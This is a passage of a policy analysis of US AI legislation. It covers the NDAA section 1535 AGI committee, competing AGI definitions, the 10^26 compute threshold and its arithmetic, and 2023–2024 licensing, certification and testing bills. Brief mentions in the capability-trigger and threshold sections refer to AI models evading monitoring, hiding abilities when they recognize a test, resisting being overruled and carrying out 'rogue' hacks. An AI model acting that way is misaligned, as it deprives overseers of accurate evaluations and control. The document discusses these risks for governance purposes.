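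Senator Rounds's bill of July 2025 called for a strategy to adopt AGI, with "ethical and policy guardrails" and novel ways to pay for it, such as purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees. Negotiators removed the list of financing methods from the enacted version. They added the duty to mitigate risk, an assessment of whether humans could override an AI system, and technical guardrails, which must preserve appropriate human decision making "to the extent practical". The law gives more attention than Rounds's bill to keeping commanders in charge, and is further from the commission's idea of a race.

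Section 1535 comes closest to addressing loss of control in its override provision, which concerns a commander's ability to overrule a system. But the section never mentions a system that might resist being overruled. Most of the dangers it describes come from adversaries or misuse.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of its January 2027 report to Congress, so outsiders can judge some of the work. The law requires no further report in the 11 months before the committee expires.

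Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material as of June 30, 2026 showing whether the department had set up the committee by the April 1 deadline or whether the committee had met. This does not prove neglect, since the law does not require the department to announce either event. They also point out that the law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Busy senior officials may send subordinates, who could write an adequate report without addressing the harder disagreements. Similar committees have helped the Pentagon modernize its software and develop autonomous systems, so the outcome depends a good deal on whether the co-chairs take an interest.

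Pressure from Congress could help. Banks's letter requested a staff briefing within 60 days and proposed questions for the committee, including how to detect secret data centers and how China might sabotage American AI development. The Pentagon's leadership may be less receptive to caution. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The committee has a duty to mitigate risk, and it will have to write its strategy for him.

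### The definitions compared

These documents set very different standards for AGI. A hypothetical AI system of late 2026 illustrates the difference. Working without supervision, it proves famous open theorems and completes software projects that would take a skilled engineer several days. However, it shows no emotional or social behaviors, such as comforting someone, negotiating or recognizing that a colleague is annoyed.

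| Source | Standard for AGI | Would this system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | At least as advanced as a person across "the full range of cognitive tasks" | Only if it has no serious cognitive gaps |
| FUTURE of AI Act, 2017 | At least as advanced as a person in "cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors" | No |
| U.S.-China commission, 2024 | At least equal to people in all cognitive domains, and better than "the sharpest human minds at every task" | Almost certainly not |
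| Krishnamoorthi, June 2025 | "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention | Depends on which capabilities count |
| Rounds's bill, July 2025 | "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", and not narrow | Probably |
| NDAA section 1535, December 2025 | None | Left to the committee |

The 2017 definition excludes the system however good its mathematics becomes. A chatbot that consoles a grieving user might come closer to meeting it, because the definition requires behavior, not real feeling. Requiring social behavior is a poor test for danger, since a system could find the flaws in a power grid's software without any social skill. There is still a reasonable argument for including it, because much human work involves dealing with people, and a system that can persuade and deceive them is more dangerous than one that cannot.

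Rounds's definition avoids this problem by counting only cognitive tasks, and it requires only "most" of them. But nobody has a list of cognitive tasks to count. Proving theorems is a tiny part of what people do for a living, so an official who counted occupations might reject the system, while one who counted kinds of reasoning might accept it. The definition also excludes systems designed for specific tasks, so a program made only for proofs and code might count as narrow, while a general-purpose model with the same abilities would probably qualify. The word "potential" lowers the standard further, because a system need not yet have shown what it can do.

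The commission's definition is the strictest. It requires a system to equal people in general and to surpass the best of them at everything, and the second standard is higher than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's threshold for superintelligence. A national program to build such a system could produce very dangerous ones long before anyone announced that it had succeeded.

The definition Krishnamoorthi gave in his opening statement is the loosest. It doesn't specify which capabilities matter, so a pocket calculator could meet it by exceeding human capabilities in arithmetic. MeriTalk's report was more specific, describing AGI as AI that performs as well as a human "across any task". DefenseScoop's report on section 1535 used a definition from IBM that also covers "any task". Both reports would give readers a stricter idea of AGI than the lawmakers had expressed.

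Section 1535 is also unclear about timing, because the committee's policy must address systems more advanced than "any existing" ones. If that means existing when the law passed in December 2025, the system in the example is covered. If it means existing when the committee does its work, the system stops being covered once someone builds it. This ambiguity is less serious than it sounds, because several of the committee's other duties apply to "advanced or general purpose" AI whether or not it is AGI. Leaving AGI undefined therefore causes few problems for a planning committee, and its members can adjust their idea of AGI as the technology changes.

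A vague definition causes more trouble when money depends on it. In June 2025, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that negotiations between Microsoft and OpenAI were stuck on the definition of AGI, and that the companies were considering using the term "superintelligence" in their contract instead. A law like the AGI Safety Act would have had the same problem. Its definition would have determined which products a company could release, so every developer would have had a reason to argue that its system still lacked some human ability. Most drafters who wanted to impose duties on companies instead chose a compute threshold, which is easier to measure.

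## Frontier models and the computing threshold

The Romney bill of December 2024 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of September 2025 both use the amount of computing that goes into training a model to determine which AI systems they cover. Lawmakers cannot name or test systems that nobody has built yet, but a developer knows in advance how much computing the training will take, and a large amount usually accompanies great ability.

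### What the number counts

A model's training compute depends mainly on its size and on how much text it learns from. During training, computers feed the model text in small pieces called tokens and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers usually estimate six operations for each parameter and each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the adjustment:

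training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold. Any further training, such as rewarding the model for correct answers, adds to the total.

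Outsiders who don't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. If the chips averaged a third of that speed for 95 days, they performed about 2 × 10^25 operations. By this estimate, GPT-4, the best-known frontier model of 2023, used about a fifth of the threshold.

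### From a temporary figure to a fixed one

The 10^26 figure entered federal policy through President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on powerful "dual-use" models, including how they were protected and how they performed in safety tests. It defined these models partly by ability, such as whether they could make it much easier for non-experts to design a biological weapon. Since no agreed test of that ability existed, the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and provided computing thresholds to use in the meantime.

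The order required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. They did not need permission to train or release a model. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

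A month before the revocation, Romney and four other senators had introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which uses 10^26 for models and 10^20 for data centers. Hawley and Blumenthal kept the 10^26 figure nine months later. The figure was a stopgap in the order, where it triggered reporting requirements, but the bills made it part of a statutory definition that determined whether a company needed the government's involvement before releasing a model. A developer would therefore have much more reason to stay just below the threshold under either bill than under the order.

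Neither bill kept the order's lower threshold for biology. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is ten times the order's biological threshold but a hundredth of the bills' threshold.

### How the two definitions differ

Besides meeting the compute threshold, a model covered by Romney's bill must be accessible to users in the United States. It must also be either "broadly capable, general-purpose, and able to complete a variety of downstream tasks" or designed for work related to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The Senate text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines an advanced system by compute alone, but its duties apply only to developers whose systems are for use in interstate or foreign commerce.

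| Hypothetical system | 2023 executive order | Romney bill | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot, 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Public weather-forecasting model, 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Protein model, 10^24 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| General-purpose model used only by its developer's staff, 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Unclear | Covered if meant for commerce |
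| The world's most capable chatbot, 8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A test based on compute alone can cover a system with no obvious connection to catastrophe, such as the weather model. This is a minor flaw, because few organizations would use that much compute on a narrow system. Romney's special provision for biology and nuclear models adds little, since a specialized model would still have to exceed 10^26 operations.

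The requirement that a model be accessible in the United States causes a more serious problem. Romney's bill provides for a review before release, when the public does not yet have access, so read literally, it might not cover a model until too late for the review. The sponsors clearly intended otherwise, since their definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". A court would probably read the condition as covering a planned American release. But a company that kept a powerful model for its own researchers could reasonably argue that it had no "users" in the relevant sense.

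The 2025 bill has its own drafting problem, because it defines "computing power" as resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI. If the operations used to run a model counted toward the threshold, a small but popular chatbot could eventually cross it by answering questions. The better reading is that only training counts, because the bill covers a system that "was trained using" the specified amount.

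Both bills also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Romney's includes anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, meaning trains it further for a particular purpose. A five-person company that adapted a very large open model to answer legal questions could be a developer under his bill, even if it spent only a few thousand dollars on computing. The 2025 bill covers only those who modify a model substantially.

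### Who may change the threshold

Romney's bill would require the Secretary of Commerce, at least every two years, to send Congress any recommended changes to the definition. The Secretary would have to base them on models' ability to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The changes would take effect only if Congress passed another law.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition at any time and on any grounds, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Federal rules usually take effect unless Congress passes a resolution to block them. The bill would also require a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, updated annually, that accounts for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. The Secretary could therefore tell Congress every year that the threshold was out of date, but could not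 change it without Congress's approval.

There is a reasonable case for keeping this power in Congress. Lowering the threshold could expose many more companies to the bill's daily fines, and elected members may not want to leave that decision to a cabinet secretary. But changes take longer when Congress has to approve them. The executive order let the Secretary of Commerce revise the technical conditions without a vote, and the European Union's AI Act, which uses 10^25 operations as a sign of systemic risk, lets the European Commission amend that figure. As a compromise, the American bills could let a new threshold take effect after a few months unless Congress objected.

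### The case for counting compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can apply before training starts. A company knows roughly how many operations a training run will take because it has to reserve and pay for the chips in advance, but it doesn't know what the finished model will be able to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that nobody could be sure beforehand at what stage of training progress the new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities could not impose duties during training.

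Officials can also check compute against physical evidence. Romney's bill would have required reports from data centers with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a common number format. At full speed, such a data center reaches the model threshold in:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent of full speed is more realistic. At that rate the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Officials can use this calculation to estimate roughly how quickly a known facility could produce a covered model.

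However, the two thresholds do not match exactly. A developer that trained for 90 days at 40 percent utilization would need a capacity of only about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the reporting level. Training the model would still make the company a covered developer, but the data center's size alone would not require a report to the government.

The threshold also spares small companies. An H100 running at 40 percent of full speed would take about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would cost around $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Most startups and university laboratories cannot afford this. Romney's bill states that new requirements should "not bar new entrants", and a high compute threshold is a simple way to meet that goal.

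### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection to the threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that required 10^26 operations would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. Romney's bill allows up to two years between recommendations, and in that time the computing needed for a dangerous ability could fall from just above the threshold to far below it.

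The rate is uncertain. A forum post from December 2025, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argued for a figure ten times higher. A commenter replied that the result depended heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods. If the commenter is right, the higher estimate is exaggerated. But the reply also points to another weakness of the threshold, which is more likely to cover an inefficient developer than an efficient one with an equally capable model.

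Supporters can answer that large developers benefit from better methods too. A company with the best methods and the most chips should still produce the most capable models, so a threshold could continue to cover those models even as smaller ones improve. This argument is plausible over several years but unreliable for any single model. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less computing for its initial training than GPT-4.5 did. Transformer attributed the change partly to a shortage of chips and partly to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computing into performance.

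Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are another difficulty. Neither bill would have required Meta to have one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, examined. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that thousands of people have copied, so lowering the threshold after research shows that such a model is dangerous will not help much. A bill could set a lower threshold for models whose developers plan to publish the weights, but this would burden universities and small companies that depend on open releases.

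Specialized models are easier to deal with. The executive order's separate biological threshold covered systems such as ESM3 without affecting small chatbots. But this approach would require Congress to identify the dangerous specialties in advance and set a threshold for each.

Both bills also leave questions about how to measure computing. Developers can train one model on the output of another, and neither bill specifies whether the computing that produced the output counts toward the threshold. Neither bill distinguishes between operations on 16-bit numbers and faster, less precise operations on 8-bit numbers. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), wrote that 8-bit operations were about twice as fast on older chips and 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. An agency could settle these questions by regulation if the statute gave it the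 authority.

The threshold can be defended more broadly as a way to select models for examination, which doesn't require it to measure danger exactly. Crossing the threshold in Romney's bill would not have shown that a model was unsafe. If the purpose is to select models for testing, failing to test a dangerous one is a worse mistake than testing a harmless one. That is a reason to set the threshold low, although a higher one would spare more small companies.

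### The Claude models of 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic published information directly relevant to the threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responds to Pachocki's proposal for shared limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital's forum thread *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The thread also quotes the statement that many used "considerably less" and reports Anthropic's clarification that the count includes training after the initial stage.

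Neither bill would have covered these models if enacted. Under the 2025 bill, the Department of Energy could not have required Anthropic to submit them for testing, and Romney's proposed office could not have reviewed them before release. By 2026 the threshold excluded some of the models that the term "frontier model" is meant to describe.

Despite the disclosure, the bills may still have covered some models. Kaplan's statement is about most models, and Nesov pointed out that it is consistent with the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26. In that case, the 2025 bill would have brought Anthropic into the testing program, but required it to hand over code and data only for the systems above the threshold. A rule that covered all of a company's models once one of them crossed the threshold would fix part of this problem, but it would not cover a company whose models all stayed below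 it.

IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, and that it has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. It also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. His expectation makes it harder to argue that the proposal is an attempt to burden rivals.

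A threshold of 10^25 would cover GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction would offset only about 15 months of progress. Congress would have to keep lowering the threshold, which the bills' updating clauses make difficult.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law, SB 53, did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving unregulated an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

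### Triggers based on revenue, use or capability

A law could use a company's revenue instead of training compute. Companies already measure revenue, and a revenue test would not become obsolete as training becomes more efficient. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but only if they also meet the compute threshold. The revenue test therefore exempts smaller companies from those duties without extending the law to models trained with less than 10^26 operations. Used alone, a revenue test would cover large companies that train no advanced models. It could also miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, which was founded in 2024 and raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

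Triggers based on use depend on how many people rely on a system or what decisions it makes. They suit harms such as unfair lending or faulty medical advice, which depend on where people use the software. They are less suitable for long-term AI risk, because a model might be dangerous while only its developer's staff have access. By the time it has millions of users, it is too late to examine it before release.

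Capability is closest to what worried the sponsors, but it is harder to measure. Pachocki proposed tracking how well a model predicts text after its initial training, which would take account of more efficient methods. Kaplan objected that later training can greatly improve a model without changing this score. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical prediction scores but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 was better at prediction. A limit based on prediction alone could therefore restrict a less capable model before a more capable one.

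Kaplan preferred to combine tests of finished models' abilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Outside evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. Such evidence is more relevant than a count of computing operations, but much of it is available only after training. The results also depend on how hard the testers try to bring out a model's abilities, and a model that recognizes a test might hide them.

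A law can use both compute and capability to decide how to regulate a model. Romney's bill partly did this, since a model's compute determined whether it needed an evaluation and its assessed risks determined whether the government could block its release. A better version would require notice and basic testing above a much lower compute threshold, and impose the expensive duties only on models that performed well enough on those tests to cause concern.

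## Licenses, self-certification, institutes and commissions, 2023 to 2024

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but not what the government may do about them. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, members of Congress made proposals ranging from the strongest, a license that companies would need for their most capable models, to the weakest, a commission that would write reports. The licensing plan never became a bill, while committees approved three of the milder proposals.

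### A license from an independent body

In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, the chair and senior minority member of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, published their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. The outline, released by Blumenthal's office, calls for a new oversight body. Companies would have to register with it if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations like facial recognition.

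To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. It would also run a public database of serious incidents and monitor AI's effects on employment. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, because the senators worried about officials moving between the regulator and the companies it regulates.

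The framework doesn't state what would happen to a company that operated without a license. It also leaves unclear whether a company would need one before training a model or only before releasing it, and how to determine whether a model is "sophisticated". CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, pointed out that a licensing system for AI developers would first require defining its key elements. According to news reports at the time, a bill was expected to follow, which could have settled these questions. The bill the same senators introduced two years later relies on testing before deployment, according to MacKenzie in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

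The framework's other main enforcement tool is liability. The oversight body and private citizens could sue companies whose AI breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that courts recognize. Congress would also clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* warned that the right to sue could produce a spate of lawsuits.

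The framework justifies these powers by harms that already existed in 2023. It names sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and election interference, and it would restrict exports of advanced models to China and Russia. It does not mention extinction, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. Yet licensing suits catastrophic harm better than deepfakes. A court can order a company to compensate someone whose image it misused, but a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and after a large enough disaster there may be nobody left to sue. Liability alone therefore gives developers too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes, and a government that takes those outcomes seriously needs a way to act beforehand.

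### Companies that certify themselves

Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, preferred to regulate how people use AI. They and four colleagues introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, S. 3312, on November 15, 2023. Its strictest rules apply to "critical-impact" systems, which make or are intended to make important decisions involving the collection of biometric data without consent, the management of critical or space-based infrastructure, or criminal justice. The use must also pose a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights. Systems solely for the Defense Department or an intelligence agency are exempt.

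Under this approach, whether a model is regulated depends on what it is used for. Suppose a power company uses a general-purpose chatbot to help control its grid. The power company is the "deployer" and has to assess the risks. The chatbot's developer only has to give the power company information, such as what data it used for training and what risks it knows about. If nobody uses the chatbot in one of the three areas, the rules for critical-impact systems do not apply to it, however capable it is, but they could apply to a much simpler program that runs a water plant.

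A deployer would have to complete a risk assessment at least 30 days before making a critical-impact system public, and update it at least every two years. It would then have 90 days to send the Secretary of Commerce a report. A deployer that finished its assessment 30 days before release could therefore file the report as late as 60 days after release. The Secretary could ask for more information but could not block a release on the basis of the review.

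Certification would come later, under testing standards issued by the Secretary of Commerce with advice from a committee of up to 15 members. Each deployer would certify that its own system met the standards, and could not issue a certificate if reasonable care would have shown it to be false or misleading. The Secretary would have a year to write a plan before issuing any standards, and a standard would normally take effect no sooner than 180 days after its issue. If the Secretary used the whole year, no standards would be in effect for about 18 months.

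American car manufacturers already self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government can investigate and order recalls. This works for cars partly because a crash test gives similar results whoever performs it. AI has few tests as reliable, so a company could certify in good faith that its system met a standard and still be wrong about its safety.

Violations were punishable by up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction involved, whichever was greater. If a company broke the law intentionally, the Secretary could forbid it to deploy a critical-impact system. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop violations of the certification rules. The government could keep a system off the market only if a company had broken a rule.

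The Senate Commerce Committee approved a revised bill on July 31, 2024. Thune said that Congress should set "basic rules of the road" that protect consumers and limit government intervention (Office of Senator Thune, 2024). The reported version, dated December 18, still relies on companies to certify themselves but gives the Secretary a new power to investigate. It also bases the larger penalty on the value of the AI product instead of the transaction. For a product worth $500 million, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion, although the bill doesn't specify how to value one.

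The committee's most important change for long-term risk was to the definition of "significant risk". The original definition required a combination of "severe, high-intensity, high-probability, and long-duration" risk, so a system with a 1 percent chance of causing a months-long blackout would probably not have qualified. The revised definition covers the risk of severe harm or a high probability of substantial harm, which means an improbable disaster can count. Without this change, the bill would have excluded most of the catastrophes that worry AI researchers, because few researchers would call any particular one highly probable.

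Even so, S. 3312 is mainly about the rights and safety of individuals. Separate rules would require deployers of "high-impact" systems, which affect access to housing, jobs, credit, education, healthcare or insurance, to report to the Commerce Department before deployment and every year afterward. The provision closest to addressing loss of control directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency, to develop methods for detecting "anomalous behavior" in AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, still considered the bill the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress, though it found several shortcomings, according to *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*.

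### Testing without the power to block

Two 2024 bills would have had the government test AI systems without regulating them. Senators Cantwell and Young introduced one of them, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178), on April 18. It would have written into law the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had recently established within NIST. A future administration could not then have abolished the institute without Congress's agreement.

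The institute would help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices, using information that was public or that companies chose to provide. The bill gives the institute's director no new enforcement authority, and a company that refused to take part would face no penalty.

The bill does name catastrophic harms. The Commerce and Energy Departments would run a joint testing program, using classified facilities if necessary. They would give priority to AI that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They would also have to consider models trained on biological data that could help someone create a pandemic. Developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt for many purposes, could volunteer them for testing. The program would end after seven years.

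The bill's confidentiality rules could have made the test results hard to use. A company would decide which of the materials it provided were confidential, and only the company and the government's testers could see those. Other agencies could receive aggregated information that did not identify its source. If the testers found that a model could help make a pathogen, the bill, read literally, would let them pass on little more than a general warning that did not name the model. The sponsors had a good reason for strict confidentiality, since companies are unlikely to volunteer their secrets without it, but an exception for urgent threats would have done little to discourage them.

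The Commerce Committee's revision gave less attention to safety. The original bill called for practices for "safe" development and methods of tracking incidents in which AI caused harm. The revised list of the institute's functions refers to "reliable and secure" development and omits incident tracking. The revision also shortened the deadline for setting up the institute from a year to 90 days. *Future of AI Innovation Act Improves Responsible AI Innovation in Federal Government*, from the free-market R Street Institute, called the bill a commendable step. The committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, the same day as S. 3312, according to LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. It did not formally report either bill until December 18, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

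The House version, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497), was weaker still. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren introduced it on September 9, 2024. It would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability under the head of NIST to evaluate AI systems and improve the science of measuring them. The center would have studied risks "across several timescales" and assessed how people might use AI to threaten economic or national security, but it could not have required companies to share data. The bill authorized $10 million for one year, about 7 percent of the likely cost of a single training run at the 10^26 threshold, and the center would have closed after six years.

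H.R. 9497 also bars federal, state, local and tribal agencies from using information that a company shares with NIST to regulate that company. If a developer submitted a model and the center found it dangerous, a state regulator could argue that the government had produced the test result itself, but the developer would reply that the result came from information it had shared. The restriction makes it safer for companies to volunteer, but it could also prevent regulators from using the most useful evidence of danger. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compares the two bills and raises a smaller drafting problem in the Senate's, which tells "the Director" to establish the institute without making clear which director that is.

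The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9497 by voice vote two days after its introduction, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed it, according to the committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had supported licensing, endorsed it too. Companies and their critics could agree on the bill because it required nothing of companies, so their endorsements are poor evidence of either side's views on mandatory testing.

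### A commission and a roadmap

Lieu had earlier proposed that Congress get advice before choosing a form of regulation. He introduced the *National AI Commission Act*, H.R. 4223, with Representatives Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo on June 20, 2023. He argued in *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill*, published by his office, that members of Congress had to be humble about how much they did not know about AI.

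The commission would have had 20 members, ten chosen by each party. The President would have appointed eight, four of them from lists supplied by the opposing party's leaders in Congress. The four party leaders in the House and Senate would have appointed three each. Members would have needed a background in computing, civil society, industry and the workforce, or government, and no single background could have accounted for a majority.

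The commission would examine whether the government could oversee "powerful artificial intelligence systems with a general purpose". It would also develop a binding approach to regulation that sorted uses of AI by risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The bill mentions "long-term guardrails" to keep AI aligned with values that all Americans share, but it does not name any particular catastrophe. Federal agencies would have to provide information on request, but the commission could not compel companies to do so. If it failed to obtain documents or testimony, it could only notify congressional committees and investigators.

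Under the bill, the commission would produce an interim report within six months of the appointment of all its members, a final report six months later and a follow-up a year after that. The interim report had to propose any urgent regulation or enforcement, and the final report had to recommend a comprehensive, binding regulatory framework. If the bill had become law on the day it was introduced, the final report would have been due in August 2024.

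A commission can give members of Congress an excuse to put off a decision. Lieu and his colleagues anticipated this objection with a clause stating that Congress could still pass other AI laws while it waited for the commission. The clause would have had no legal effect, since Congress can always pass other laws, and it could not have stopped members from using the commission as a reason to delay. The bill went no further than the House Science Committee, although 11 members from both parties had sponsored it by October 2024, according to LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act*.

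In May 2024, after a series of closed forums, Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young published a roadmap for AI policy. In its passage on AGI, which Wasil and Durgin quote, the senators asked the relevant committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and then develop "an appropriate policy framework based on that analysis". The senators did not state their own view of how large the risk was. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal framework, the roadmap was not binding, and committees could ignore the request without consequences.

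The roadmap also called for federal spending on AI outside defense to reach at least $32 billion a year. Civil society critics complained that it was much more specific about this money than about rules for companies. The senators answered that committees have the authority and expertise to write those rules. This fairly describes how Congress works, but four of the senators most interested in AI had still spent months on the subject without choosing between a license, a testing program and no new regulation.

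### Rules for a single hazard

Some members wrote bills about one danger rather than the general question. Senator Markey introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, S. 1394, on May 1, 2023, with Senators Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. It forbids federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, without "meaningful human control". The bill defines this as human control over selecting and engaging targets and over the time, location and manner of use.

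S. 1394 is more explicit about catastrophe than any of the broader proposals. Its findings state that a large nuclear war would kill millions of people and cause firestorms, radioactive fallout, failed harvests and catastrophic changes to the climate. It is also easier to enforce than a rule about AGI, because it restrains only the government, whose money Congress already controls.

The ban covers an AI system that launches weapons by itself, which Willis and colleagues considered much less likely than one that misleads commanders with a false warning. The ban would not apply if a false warning persuaded a president to order a launch, because a human would have chosen the targets and the time. The bill's findings quote a Pentagon policy that keeps humans involved in actions "critical to informing" the President's decision, but the ban does not cover those actions.

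Congress later adopted a milder, nonbinding statement on the subject, a "sense of Congress" in the defense act for fiscal year 2025. According to AGORA's summary, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it is U.S. policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or alter how the military validates command communications, and that a president's decision to use nuclear weapons should still require positive human action. The reference to communications comes closer to addressing the danger of false information than Markey's ban does.

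In July 2023, Markey and Senator Ted Budd introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which took the same approach to biological weapons. It would have directed federal health officials to assess whether AI could help someone develop dangerous pathogens and to prepare for that threat. The bill placed no duties on AI developers, so the officials would have had to rely on public information and companies' cooperation.

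### One dangerous model under each proposal

Suppose a company's staff discover that their new general-purpose chatbot can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The company keeps the discovery to itself and plans to release the chatbot next month. Nobody intends to use it for infrastructure, policing or biometrics.

| Proposal | Would the company have to tell the government before release? | Could the government stop the release? |
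|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework | Probably, to obtain a license | Probably, by refusing the license |
| S. 3312 | No | No |
| S. 4178 | No, testing is voluntary | No |
| H.R. 9497 | No, testing is voluntary | No |
| H.R. 4223 | No | No, but the commission could recommend a law |
| S. 1394 | No | No |

S. 3312 would require the company to tell users of an online platform that they were reading AI-generated text, but this would not address the pathogen. Only the framework might have prevented the release, but it was the only proposal in the table without bill text, so Congress could not have enacted it. Romney's December 2024 bill was the first bill of the period to propose a review before release.

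### The argument over licensing

The case for licensing depends on three premises:

1. Some AI models can cause harm so severe that nobody could repair it afterward.
2. A regulator can identify those models before their release.
3. A licensing requirement would prevent companies from releasing them.

The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* supported licenses for models like GPT-4, along with safety practices, liability and controls on the spread of advanced AI. Normally a company can sell a product until someone shows that it is harmful, but a company that needs a license has to satisfy the regulator first. This is a large advantage when the harm cannot be undone.

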